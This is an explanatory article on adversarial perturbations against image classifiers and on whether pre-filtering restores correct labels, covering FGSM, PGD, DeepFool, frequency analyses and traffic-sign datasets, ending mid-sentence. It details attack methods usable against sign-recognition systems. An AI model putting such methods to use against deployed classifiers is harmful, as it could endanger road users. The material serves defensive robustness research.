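# Adversarial perturbations on image classifiers, and whether filtering the image restores the right answer

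## Image classifiers, perturbations and attackers: the basics

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "stop sign" or "speed limit 60". Most classifiers in this field are neural networks trained on labelled examples. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed to make a classifier give a wrong label. A person still recognises the object and often cannot tell the changed image from the original. In the best-known case, reprinted in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019), a network called GoogLeNet labels a photograph of a panda correctly, but labels it "gibbon" with high confidence after researchers add a faint pattern that looks like noise.

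Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found the effect in image-recognition networks and named the altered pictures "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). The US standards institute, NIST (2025), credits Battista Biggio and colleagues with discovering it independently, also in 2013, and dates attacks on spam filters to 2004.

One response is to process every image before classification, in the hope that the processing wipes out the perturbation and the right label comes back. The name for this here is correction, and the arrangement is simple:

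camera image → filter → classifier → label

"Filter" covers anything from smoothing the image to rebuilding it with a second neural network. Correction, which tries to restore the right label, differs from detection, which flags a suspicious image and leaves it unlabeled. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) treats the two as separate lines of research. The difference matters for traffic signs because a driving system that only detects a suspicious image still lacks the information on the sign.

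### From pixels to a label

A digital image is a grid of numbers. In a grey-scale image, each pixel holds one number from 0 (black) to 255 (white), as Farias and Ramakrishnan (2024) explain in *Deep Learning for Computer Vision*. A colour image holds three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, so the 800 × 600 example image in a Stanford lecture by Li, Adeli and colleagues (2026) contains 1,440,000 numbers. Researchers usually divide these numbers by 255, so that they run from 0 to 1 and a difference of one grey level equals 1/255, or about 0.004.

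The network takes these numbers as one long list, x, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds learned constants and applies a simple non-linear function, commonly one that replaces negative numbers by zero. The last layer produces one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, written z₁, z₂ and so on, and they can be any size, positive or negative. A function called softmax then converts them into positive numbers that add up to one:

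pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₖ))

Here k is the number of classes and pᵢ is the probability that the network assigns to class i. The label is the class with the largest probability, which is always the class with the largest logit.

A toy classifier with made-up weights shows the arithmetic. It has one layer, no added constants, and two classes, "stop" and "yield". Its input is four grey pixels with the values 153, 102, 51 and 102, or 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 after division by 255. The weights for "stop" are 4, −2, 3 and 1, and those for "yield" are −2, 3, −1 and 6. The logit for "stop" is 4 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.4 + 3 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.4 = 2.6, and the same calculation for "yield" gives 2.2. Softmax turns these into 60% and 40%, so the label is "stop".

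### The gradient with respect to the pixels

Training relies on a loss, which measures how wrong the network is on a given image. The usual choice for classifiers is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class. It is close to zero when that probability is close to one, and grows without limit as the probability falls towards zero. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, each giving the rate at which the loss would rise if one of the numbers it depends on increased slightly. The back-propagation algorithm computes all the slopes together by working backwards through the layers.

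To train a network, an engineer holds the image fixed, computes the slopes of the loss with respect to the weights, and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. An attacker instead holds the weights fixed, computes the slopes with respect to the pixels, and adjusts the pixels to raise the loss on the correct label. Wiyatno and colleagues describe this as, in effect, "undoing training". The attacker can do this with the same method used to train the network, without understanding what the network has learned.

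In the toy example, the slopes for the four pixels are about −2.4, 2.0, −1.6 and 2.0. The attacker therefore darkens pixels one and three and brightens pixels two and four. Shifting each by 8 grey levels changes the pixel values to 145, 110, 43 and 110. The logits become 2.35 for "stop" and 2.58 for "yield", the probability of "stop" drops from 60% to 44%, and the label flips. The scores for the two labels were already close in the toy example, unlike the top scores for the panda.

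Random changes do far less damage than adversarial perturbations of the same size. Szegedy and colleagues tested both on handwritten digits, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Adversarial perturbations with a typical size of about 0.06 per pixel, or about 16 grey levels, reduced the accuracy of the networks they were computed for to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, more than fifteen times as large, left the digits hardly readable, but the network still labelled 51% of them correctly. Adversarial perturbations therefore differ from ordinary camera noise, and a filter's success against camera noise does not show that it will work against an attack.

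### The formal definition

Write f for the classifier, x for the original image, y for its correct label and δ (delta) for the perturbation. An adversarial example is an image

x′ = x + δ, with size(δ) ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y,

where ε (epsilon) is the largest size allowed. The new pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1, since otherwise x′ would not be an image at all, and attack programs clip any value that strays outside. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give essentially this definition and spell out the assumption behind it: a change smaller than ε does not alter what the picture really shows, so the old label remains the right one.

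Many papers count an attack as successful only if the classifier labelled x correctly beforehand, while some count any change of label. Restoring the right answer makes sense only under the stricter rule, because under the looser one the classifier may have mislabelled the image before the attack.

There are also two ways to pose the attacker's problem. One fixes ε and looks for the perturbation within that limit that raises the loss most. The other, which Szegedy and colleagues used, looks for the smallest perturbation that produces the wrong label. Experiments of the first kind measure how many images change label at a given ε, while those of the second measure the average perturbation size, so their results are hard to compare.

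An untargeted attack aims for any wrong label, f(x′) ≠ y, while a targeted attack aims for a label t that the attacker has picked in advance, f(x′) = t. Targeted attacks are harder, and they are better evidence of possible harm. Wiyatno and colleagues point out that ImageNet, a large photograph collection, has separate classes for Siberian huskies and Alaskan malamutes, so an untargeted attack may only make the classifier confuse two wolf-like dogs. With traffic signs, a comparable error would be reading "speed limit 70" as "speed limit 80", which is less serious than reading a stop sign as a priority sign. The choice of target also affects the measured results. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) reports results separately for a random target, the easiest target and the hardest target.

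### Three ways to measure a change

The definition above doesn't specify how to measure a perturbation's size. Carlini and Wagner list three widely used measures, and attacks are named after the one they limit.

The L∞ ("L-infinity") size of a perturbation is the largest change to any single pixel value, regardless of how many pixels change. The L2 size is the perturbation's Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L0 size is the number of pixels changed by any amount. In a colour image, Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its three colour values has changed.

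The toy perturbation moved four pixels by 8 grey levels each. Its L∞ size is 8, its L2 size is √(64 + 64 + 64 + 64) = 16, and its L0 size is 4. The attacker could instead have darkened only the first pixel, by 18 grey levels, which is barely enough to flip the label.

| Change to the four pixels, in grey levels | L∞ | L2 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −8, +8, −8, +8 | 8 | 16 | 4 |
| −18, 0, 0, 0 | 18 | 18 | 1 |

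An L∞ limit of 8 grey levels permits a slight shift in every pixel but rules out a single dark pixel among unchanged neighbours, while an L0 limit of one pixel does the opposite. Smoothing removes the lone dark pixel much more easily than the widespread shift.

Most papers state ε for L∞ attacks as a fraction of 255. A common value is 8/255, which lets each pixel value move up or down by at most 8 grey levels, about 3% of the full range. A pixel at 120 can end anywhere from 112 to 128, while a pixel at 3 can end anywhere from 0 to 11 because values below 0 are clipped. Much smaller changes fool some networks. Carlini and Wagner made Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, mislabel images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, a difference of one grey level that nobody can see.

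Interpreting an L2 figure requires knowing the pixel scale and the number of pixels. The toy perturbation has an L2 size of 16 on the scale from 0 to 255, but 0.063 on the scale from 0 to 1. If every value changes by 8/255, the L2 size is about 1.7 for a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels and about 38 for one of 800 × 600, though the two changes look equally faint. Szegedy and colleagues avoided this dependence on image size by dividing by the number of pixels before taking the root, so their distortions look tiny beside later L2 figures that leave out the division.

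Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that none of the three measures matches human perception well. Shifting a whole picture one pixel to the left can produce a large L2 size, though a viewer would hardly notice. An attacker who puts a sticker on a stop sign is not bound by an L∞ limit. Carlini and colleagues accept that such limits fit real threats poorly, but defend using them because they make claims testable. They add that a system which fails under small, tightly limited changes will almost certainly fail under realistic ones. However, a filter that passes an L∞ test may still fail against a sticker.

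### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its structure and weights, and can compute the gradient exactly. A black-box attacker cannot see inside the model but, as NIST describes, can send it images and study the outputs. If the model returns probabilities, the attacker can estimate the gradient from how they change. If it returns only a label, the attacker can search along the boundary between two labels, and recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

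Another black-box method is to train a substitute model, compute the perturbation on it, and hope that the perturbation also fools the real target. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues found that only 7% to 20% of the smallest effective perturbations transferred between two digit classifiers of different widths. NIST uses "gray-box" for attackers with partial knowledge of the model, such as its structure but not its weights.

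Researchers mostly test defences against white-box attackers, who have full knowledge of the system, even though real attackers will seldom know that much. Carlini and colleagues justify this with Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule of cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. A defence that holds against an attacker with full knowledge also holds against one with partial knowledge, but the reverse doesn't follow.

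An attacker facing a classifier with a filter in front of it may or may not take the filter into account. If g is the filter, the complete system computes f(g(x)). In a static attack, the attacker looks for a δ with f(x + δ) ≠ y and never tests the result on the complete system. In an adaptive attack, the attacker looks for a δ with f(g(x + δ)) ≠ y, so the perturbation must still cause an error after filtering.

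The term "white-box" does not reliably indicate whether a paper tested a static or an adaptive attacker. He and colleagues assume that both "static" and "adaptive" adversaries know the classifier completely, whereas the NIST definition of a white-box attack includes knowledge of the defences. A paper on filtering can thus report success against "white-box attacks" when the attacker had every weight of the network but did not know that a filter existed. A black-box attacker may be better placed, because anyone who queries the deployed system gets answers based on the filtered image, and so adapts to the filter without needing to know that it is there.

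A static test uses an attacker who is unaware of the defence, and Carlini and colleagues call withstanding such an attacker "an absolute bare-minimum". That is a fair judgement on security claims, but a static test still measures a narrower property, how much of an existing perturbation a given filter removes. Most of the evidence for simple filters comes from static tests.

### The image collections

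Most of the test images in the experiments on filtering come from five standard collections. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits from 0 to 9, each 28 × 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). The ImageNet challenge has millions of photographs, and the usual classification task has 1,000 classes (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), hosted by Ruhr University Bochum, has more than 50,000 photographs in 43 classes, each showing one sign, at sizes from 15 × 15 to 250 × 250 pixels. UC San Diego's *LISA Traffic Sign Dataset* has 7,855 annotated American signs of 47 types on 6,610 video frames, the smallest measuring 6 × 6 pixels.

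Image size affects how much detail a filter removes. A block of 3 × 3 pixels covers a quarter of the smallest LISA sign but only a tiny fraction of an 800 × 600 photograph, so a filter setting that is harmless on large photographs can erase the digits on a distant speed-limit sign.

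## Why a small change to the pixels can change the label

Unlike the toy classifier, real classifiers also mislabel images on which the right class had scored well above the others. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed this to the number of pixels. The change to each pixel moves the score very little, but thousands of these changes add up when they all move it in the same direction.

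### Thousands of small pushes

Suppose that a classifier computes a weighted sum of its n inputs, w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, and that this score measures how far a wrong class is ahead of the right one. Adding a perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ. Under an L∞ limit, each input can move by anything from −ε to +ε. The attacker therefore gains most by moving every input by the full ε, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where its weight is negative:

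δ = ε · sign(w)

Every term in the sum then pushes the score up, and the total shift is

w·δ = ε (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε m n,

where m is the average absolute weight. The limit ε stays the same however many pixels the image has, but the shift grows with n.

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 inputs. With an average absolute weight of 0.01 and ε = 8/255, or about 0.0314, the attack shifts the difference between the logits by 0.0314 × 0.01 × 3,072 ≈ 0.96, although each input contributes only about 0.0003 on average. With two classes, a lead of 0.96 between the logits corresponds to probabilities of 72% and 28%, and the attack removes any lead up to that size.

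If a coin toss instead decides whether each input moves up or down by ε, most of the pushes cancel. The average shift is zero, and its typical size is ε√(w₁² + … + wₙ²). If all the weights have the same size, this equals ε m √n, or 0.0314 × 0.01 × 55.4 ≈ 0.017. The aligned perturbation produces a shift n/√n = √3,072 ≈ 55 times as large, though both change every pixel value by exactly 8 grey levels. (The factor is lower when the weights differ in size, about 44 if they follow a bell curve.) For random noise to produce a typical shift of 0.96, each value would have to move by about 440 grey levels, which is more than the full range of 255. This is why random noise of the same size is mostly harmless, which fits Szegedy and colleagues' result on digits.

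The formula is exact for a truly linear classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and the aligned perturbation at ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. This ε is large, but the digits are almost pure black and white, and people can still read them.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are close to linear, because engineers build them from nearly linear parts that are easy to train. The gradient then takes the place of w, and one step of size ε along its signs (the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM) should be enough to fool the network. On digits, such a step made a deep network mislabel 89.4% of the test images. Training the network on images with random noise of the same size only lowered the error rate to 86.2%. Random noise almost never points in the harmful direction, so a network learns little from it about resisting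 an attack. Adversarial training, which uses attacked images with their correct labels, lowered the error rate to 17.9%.

### What the linear account leaves out

A network whose units replace negative numbers with zero is exactly linear only while the same units stay switched on. When a change to the image switches a unit on or off, the effective weights change. The boundary between two labels therefore consists of many flat pieces joined at angles, and it can curve over a distance.

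*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear account directly by computing these pieces along straight lines through image space. The original image and its FGSM version lay on different pieces, and the line between them crossed more pieces than lines in random directions did. The paper concluded that this falsifies the basic assumption of the linear explanation. The result does refute the literal claim that the network is linear around each image, but it is weaker evidence against the practical claim, since a score can climb steadily even if its graph is made of many short segments. Goodfellow and colleagues' plots of the scores along the attack direction show long straight stretches. The figure of 0.96 is best read as an estimate for small steps, and attacks that recompute the gradient as they go can adjust when it changes.

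Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, wrote that the linear explanation was generally accepted, and proposed a rival one based on how the boundary between classes tilts. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) gave a later geometric account in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They started from images of pure noise, adjusted the pixels until a network assigned more than 90% probability to a chosen class, and measured in how many independent directions the resulting images varied. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions. Real photographs of one class varied in about 10, or about 20 by a second measure. If the region that a network confidently labels "cat" extends in nearly every direction, almost any picture lies close to it.

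Part of that number may come from the method, because the starting noise already varies in every direction and the search stops as soon as the network is confident. The comparison between networks is better evidence. Across 18 networks, Salvatore and colleagues found that those with lower-dimensional regions had higher robust accuracy, the share of test images labeled correctly under attack. Even for the most robust networks, the dimension remained far from the figure for real photographs.

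### Real but fragile patterns

Training gives weight to patterns that people cannot see, which neither the algebra nor the geometry explains. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that it does so because those patterns help predict the label. Training rewards only accuracy, so a faint texture that correlates with cats is as useful as a pair of ears.

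The paper defines features for two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image x into a number. It is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average, so it tends to agree with the label. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even when an attacker picks the worst allowed perturbation for every image. A fragile feature, which the paper calls a "non-robust feature", is useful but not robustly useful.

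Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea with a relabelling experiment:

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose another class as the target, such as "cat".
2. Compute a small perturbation that makes an ordinary network label the image "cat".
3. Store the perturbed image with the label "cat". To a person it is a mislabelled dog.
4. Repeat this for the whole training set, train a new network on the result, and test it on ordinary, unaltered images with their correct labels.

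When the targets were random, the new network labelled most ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, while guessing would get 10% right. It would have learned nothing useful if the perturbations were meaningless noise that exploited quirks of one network. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with similar results. The table gives accuracy on ordinary test images, including those from a restricted version of ImageNet.

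| Training images | CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues | CIFAR-10, Crawford and colleagues | Restricted ImageNet, Ilyas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images, correct labels | 95.3% | 94.1% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 62.0% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, targets set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 33.4% | 64.4% |

The fixed rule is the stricter test. It might label every dog "cat" and every cat "deer", so that a network relying on the visible shape of a dog would consistently learn the wrong answer. The new network still does far better than chance on real dogs, which it can only have learned from the perturbations. With random targets, the visible shapes should not help predict the label, though Ilyas and colleagues report that a small part of the accuracy may come from visible features that the perturbation strengthens slightly.

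If the perturbation consists of the same kinds of pattern that the network uses on clean images, a filter that removes it will also remove useful evidence. Accuracy on clean images will then fall unless engineers retrain the network to work without those patterns.

Fragile features don't account for every attack. Ilyas and colleagues cite Preetum Nakkiran, who built perturbations that fool one network but are almost useless for training a new one. Crawford and colleagues call such cases "adversarial bugs". To measure how common they are, they trained four more networks for each attacked network, using the same design but different random starting weights. If a perturbation fooled the first network but hardly changed the joint output of the other four, they attributed the error to that network alone. On CIFAR-10, about 40% of the successful perturbations at ε = 3/255 moved the joint output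 by less than a tenth of the usual distance between the two classes, compared with 0.2% at 8/255.

The two types respond very differently to image processing. Crawford and colleagues applied random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes to images attacked at ε = 16/255. This restored the right label for about 86% of the images with deliberately network-specific perturbations, but for only 4.5% of those attacked in the ordinary way, with many small gradient steps (projected gradient descent, or PGD). The network had seen the same flips and crops in training, so the figures don't carry over directly to a median filter. They do suggest that a correction can restore most labels under one set of perturbations and very few under another with the same ε.

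### Why perturbations transfer between models

The linear account explains why a perturbation computed on a substitute network often fools the target network too. Two networks trained for the same task end up with similar effective weights, so a perturbation aligned with one network's weights is largely aligned with the other's. The alignment does not have to be exact, because any direction that raises the loss will work if ε is large enough.

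Goodfellow and colleagues checked whether different models also make the same mistakes. They attacked a deep digit network and showed the resulting images to a simple linear classifier and to a strongly non-linear one. When both models were wrong, the linear classifier chose the same wrong digit as the deep network 84.6% of the time, and the non-linear one did so 54.3% of the time. This supports the linear account. But 54.3% is well above chance for nine possible wrong digits, so similar weights are probably only part of the reason.

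Fragile features offer a second reason why perturbations made for one network can fool another. These features belong to the data, so any network trained on similar data can learn them. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on relabelled images made with one source network. The source network's perturbations most often fooled the designs that had learned most from those images. The bugs that Crawford and colleagues measured also fit this explanation. They are common among very small perturbations and by definition do not transfer, which may help to explain why Szegedy and colleagues saw such low transfer rates for the smallest perturbations that worked.

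In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) look for the cause in the way networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions. The ImageNet classifier ResNet-18, for example, computes 1,000 class scores from 512 numbers. The directions that represent different classes therefore cannot all be at right angles, so moving along one also changes the scores of other classes. An attacker can combine many of these side effects. In small artificial networks, the perturbations that PGD found closely matched the best ones predicted from these overlaps, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.92 (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated). As the overlaps in separate networks became more alike, the transfer rate between them rose from 5% to 98%.

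Stevinson and colleagues found consistent evidence in image classifiers, but they say this crowding is enough to make a classifier vulnerable, not that every vulnerable classifier has it. Gorton and Lewis (2025) suggest in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that crowding may be the main cause. They report that adversarial training changes the amount of crowding in a ResNet18, but note that researchers have not agreed on a fundamental mechanism. The explanations are compatible, because fragile patterns in the data could determine which directions a network learns, and crowding could make those directions easier to exploit.

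### Is the perturbation high-frequency noise?

Denoising works best when the unwanted part of an image differs clearly from the picture, and the usual assumption is that a perturbation differs in spatial frequency, which measures how quickly brightness changes across an image. A clear sky has low frequencies because its brightness changes gradually. Edges, print and grain have high frequencies, and a pattern that alternates between light and dark at every pixel has the highest frequency possible. The Fourier transform splits any image or perturbation into a sum of wave patterns and gives the strength of each. A low-pass filter keeps the low-frequency waves and removes the high-frequency ones, which blurs the image.

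How much of a perturbation is removed by averaging each pixel with its eight neighbours depends on the perturbation's pattern. If it alternates between +8 and −8 grey levels in a chessboard pattern, each 3 × 3 block contains five values of one sign and four of the other. These average to less than one grey level, so the perturbation almost disappears. If the perturbation instead raises a whole patch by 8, the average inside the patch is still 8, so the filter removes nothing there. Defences that blur or compress images rely on the first case, as does BlurNet, a defence for traffic-sign classifiers.

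Blurring attacked images partly supports the assumption. In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) attacked convolutional networks, which scan an image with small learned filters, at ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10. They then blurred the images using a low-pass filter with an adjustable cut-off. Under heavy blur, the networks did about equally badly on clean and attacked images. As the filter let more detail through, accuracy on the attacked images rose to a peak of around 40% and then fell to zero, while accuracy on the clean images kept rising. Much of the attack was evidently in the fine detail, but even at the best cut-off the networks misclassified more than half of the attacked images.

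One reason is that the perturbation affects coarse structure as well as fine detail. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, found that PGD perturbations against an ordinary network were spread about evenly over all frequencies. They look high-frequency only in comparison with natural photographs, which are strongest at low frequencies. Some of the fine detail may be a by-product of the attack method. An L∞ attack usually moves each value by the full +ε or −ε, and Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, point out that keeping only the signs turns some low-frequency content into high-frequency content.

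Chen and colleagues' blurring experiment used perturbations that were not adapted to the blur. An attacker who expects a blur can put the whole perturbation into low frequencies from the start. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, tried this on leading ImageNet defences from a 2017 competition. The defences based on adversarial training were roughly as vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations as undefended networks. The perturbations were visible at the competition's limit of 16/255. Maiya and colleagues, who used a limit of 4/255 on ImageNet, report that low-frequency perturbations on larger images can be invisible.

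Two recent papers also found that low-frequency perturbations can fool models. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) describes an attack that builds perturbations through an image-generating network. These perturbations transfer well between models, and their strength is concentrated at the lowest frequencies. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) tested models that process both images and text, using 400 samples and a perturbation limit of ε = 8/255. Attacks confined to low frequencies succeeded 79.0% of the time, and those confined to high frequencies succeeded 82.25% of the time. By contrast, *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) found that attacks on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, depended on middle and high frequencies, and that low-frequency attacks were inefficient. The last two results may both be right, because a limit as large as 8/255 can let an inefficient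 attack succeed.

The answer also depends on the images, the network and its training. Maiya and colleagues confined each attack to a single frequency and compared how much damage the attacks did. Chen and colleagues removed frequencies from finished perturbations and tested both convolutional networks and vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports the results of filtering out low or high frequencies.

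| Network and training | Images | Frequencies that carry the attack | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, ordinary | CIFAR-10 | High | Maiya and colleagues |
| Convolutional, adversarial | CIFAR-10 | Low | Maiya and colleagues |
| Convolutional, ordinary or adversarial | ImageNet, Tiny ImageNet | Low to middle | Maiya and colleagues |
| Convolutional, ordinary | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | Middle and high | Chen and colleagues |
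| Vision transformer, ordinary | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | Low and middle | Chen and colleagues |
| Convolutional, adversarial | CIFAR-10 | Low and middle | Chen and colleagues |
| Ordinary | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | Low and high | *A Spectral Perspective* |
| Ordinary | Tiny ImageNet | Mainly low | *A Spectral Perspective* |

The sources agree that adversarial training moves the attack on CIFAR-10 towards lower frequencies. They disagree about ordinary convolutional networks on Tiny ImageNet, perhaps because restricting an attack to certain frequencies as it is made measures something different from filtering a finished attack. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) gives some support for the difference between image collections, reporting that an ordinary ImageNet transformer relied less on high frequencies than an ordinary CIFAR-10 model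 did.

Maiya and colleagues shrank their ImageNet pictures and still found the same frequency pattern, so the pattern seems to depend more on what the pictures show than on their size. Traffic signs may therefore behave differently from CIFAR-10, even though many sign images are about as small. An engineer working with signs has to measure which frequencies matter on sign images.

Even when the perturbation is in the fine detail, some of the information that identifies the picture is there too. Yin and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet images that kept only the high frequencies. The images looked almost blank to a person, but the networks labelled about half of them correctly. Blurring therefore lowers accuracy on clean images, even when the network is retrained with the blur. When Yin and colleagues trained networks with a low-pass filter, clean accuracy dropped from 96.3% to 92.4%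 on CIFAR-10 and from 76.2% to 70.8% on ImageNet.

The perturbation may itself blur the image slightly. In *Fast Preemptive Robustification*, Liang and Pun (2026) computed perturbations for the same image on ten different networks, averaged them, and compared the average with the image's own edges and fine texture. The cosine similarity was about −0.2, so the part of the attack shared across networks slightly weakens the detail already in the picture. This effect accounts for only about 4% of the averaged perturbation's strength (0.2 squared), and it was close to zero with a single network. A smoothing filter cannot undo this part of the attack and probably adds to it.

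## The main families of attack

Every attack algorithm searches through possible pixel changes. The search method determines how long the attack takes and what pattern it leaves on the image. The pattern may be a faint grain over every pixel, a few bright dots or flat coloured blocks. A filter that removes the dots can leave the blocks almost untouched.

### One step: FGSM

FGSM moves every pixel value by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss L on the correct label y:

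x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here ∇ₓL(x, y) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The attack requires one forward pass and one backward pass through the network.

A classifier with three grey pixels and invented weights is small enough to attack by hand. Its score is

s = 3x₁ − x₂ + 2x₃ − 0.7

and the label is "stop" if s is positive and "yield" if s is negative. The probability of "stop" is p = 1/(1 + exp(−s)). The image shows a stop sign, with pixel values of 102, 204 and 51, or 0.4, 0.8 and 0.2.

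1. The score is 1.2 − 0.8 + 0.4 − 0.7 = 0.1, so p is 52.5% and the label is "stop".
2. The loss is −ln p, and its slope for each pixel is −(1 − p) times that pixel's weight. The three slopes are −1.43, 0.48 and −0.95.
3. Their signs are −1, +1 and −1.
4. With ε = 8/255, the new pixel values are 94, 212 and 43.
5. The score falls by (8/255) × (3 + 1 + 2) = 0.188, to −0.088. The probability of "stop" is now 47.8%, and the label is "yield".

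An L∞ limit caps the change to each pixel separately, so the second pixel moved as far as the first, even though it affects the score only a third as much.

In a deep network the slopes change along the way, so one long step can miss. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio measured the effect in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), using Inception v3 on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. FGSM halved the share of correct labels even at the smallest limits, starting at 2 grey levels. Raising the limit to 32 hardly reduced accuracy further. Accuracy approached zero only near 128 grey levels, where people could no longer recognise the pictures either.

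### Many small steps: BIM and PGD

Kurakin and colleagues' remedy was to take small steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Their basic iterative method (BIM) starts from the original image, x₀ = x, and repeats

xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₖ, y)))

where α is the step size. The clipping keeps every pixel value within ε of its original value and inside the valid range. A pixel that reaches its limit stays there, but it can move back if its slope later changes sign. Kurakin and colleagues used steps of one grey level and set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives ten steps for ε = 8.

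BIM produced better adversarial images than FGSM up to an ε of about 48 grey levels. A targeted version lowers the loss on a chosen label t instead of raising the loss on the correct one, so it subtracts the gradient term. When Kurakin and colleagues chose the label to which the network gave the lowest probability, the attack made the network misclassify most of the images it had classified correctly, even at a fairly small ε.

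Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses the same update but usually starts from a random point within the limit. Projection means replacing a point outside the allowed region with the nearest point inside it. For an L∞ limit, the region is a box, and projection is the clipping just described. For an L2 limit, the region is a ball, and the attacker scales down the whole perturbation. If the perturbation has length 2 and ε is 0.5, multiplying it by 0.25 brings it back to the surface of the ball.

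A gradient search can get stuck at a poor solution, so attackers often run PGD from several random starts and keep the best result. Running 100 steps from each of 20 starts is 2,000 steps in total, which takes about 2,000 times as much computation as FGSM.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested how much the starting point matters. They ran PGD from 100,000 random points for each of several digits and CIFAR-10 images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, but the perturbations were far apart, at angles close to 90° to one another. One image therefore has many unrelated perturbations that work about equally well, and a filter has to remove all of them to protect the image.

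Mądry and colleagues conjectured from these results that a network that withstands PGD would withstand any attack that relies only on gradients. This conjecture made PGD the usual benchmark for white-box tests. The conjecture does not cover attacks that search without gradients, and PGD can fail when a defence makes the gradients useless without making the classifier more robust.

### The smallest change: DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner

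FGSM, BIM and PGD use the full ε the attacker allows, even if half as much would change the label. A smallest-change attack instead searches for the nearest image that the classifier labels differently.

For a linear two-class model, the answer is a formula. If the score is s and the weights are w, the shortest route to the boundary runs straight along w:

δ = −(s / ‖w‖₂²) · w

In the three-pixel example, s is 0.1 and ‖w‖₂² is 9 + 1 + 4 = 14. The pixels change by −5.5, +1.8 and −3.6 grey levels, so those with the largest weights change most. The perturbation's L2 size is 6.8 grey levels, compared with 13.9 for the FGSM step.

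DeepFool, an attack designed for deep networks (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015), applies this formula repeatedly. At each step it treats the network as linear around the current image, estimates the distance to the boundary with every other class, and moves the image to the nearest boundary. It then recomputes the slopes and continues until the label changes. Finally, it lengthens the perturbation by 2% so that the image crosses the boundary rather than landing exactly on it.

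The extra 2% can determine whether the attack succeeds, because stored images hold only whole grey levels. Rounding the exact solution in the three-pixel example gives −5, +2 and −4, which leaves the score just above zero and the label at "stop". With the extra 2%, rounding gives −6, +2 and −4, and the label changes. Carlini and Wagner pointed out that earlier work had mostly ignored rounding, and they counted an attack as successful only if it still worked after rounding.

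Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared the methods by dividing each perturbation's L2 size by that of the image. On GoogLeNet, this ratio was 0.19% for DeepFool and 4.7% for FGSM, but DeepFool took 0.8 seconds per image and FGSM took 0.08. The comparison favours DeepFool because FGSM limits the perturbation's L∞ size, not its L2 size. They also used a single ε for FGSM across all the images, just large enough to fool the network on 90% of them, so the easier images were perturbed more than necessary. On a CIFAR-10 network, Szegedy and colleagues' original attack found perturbations about as small as DeepFool's, but took more than 50 seconds per image, compared with 1.1 seconds for DeepFool.

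DeepFool takes the nearest wrong label. Carlini and Wagner built a stronger search for a chosen target t, which minimises a sum of two terms:

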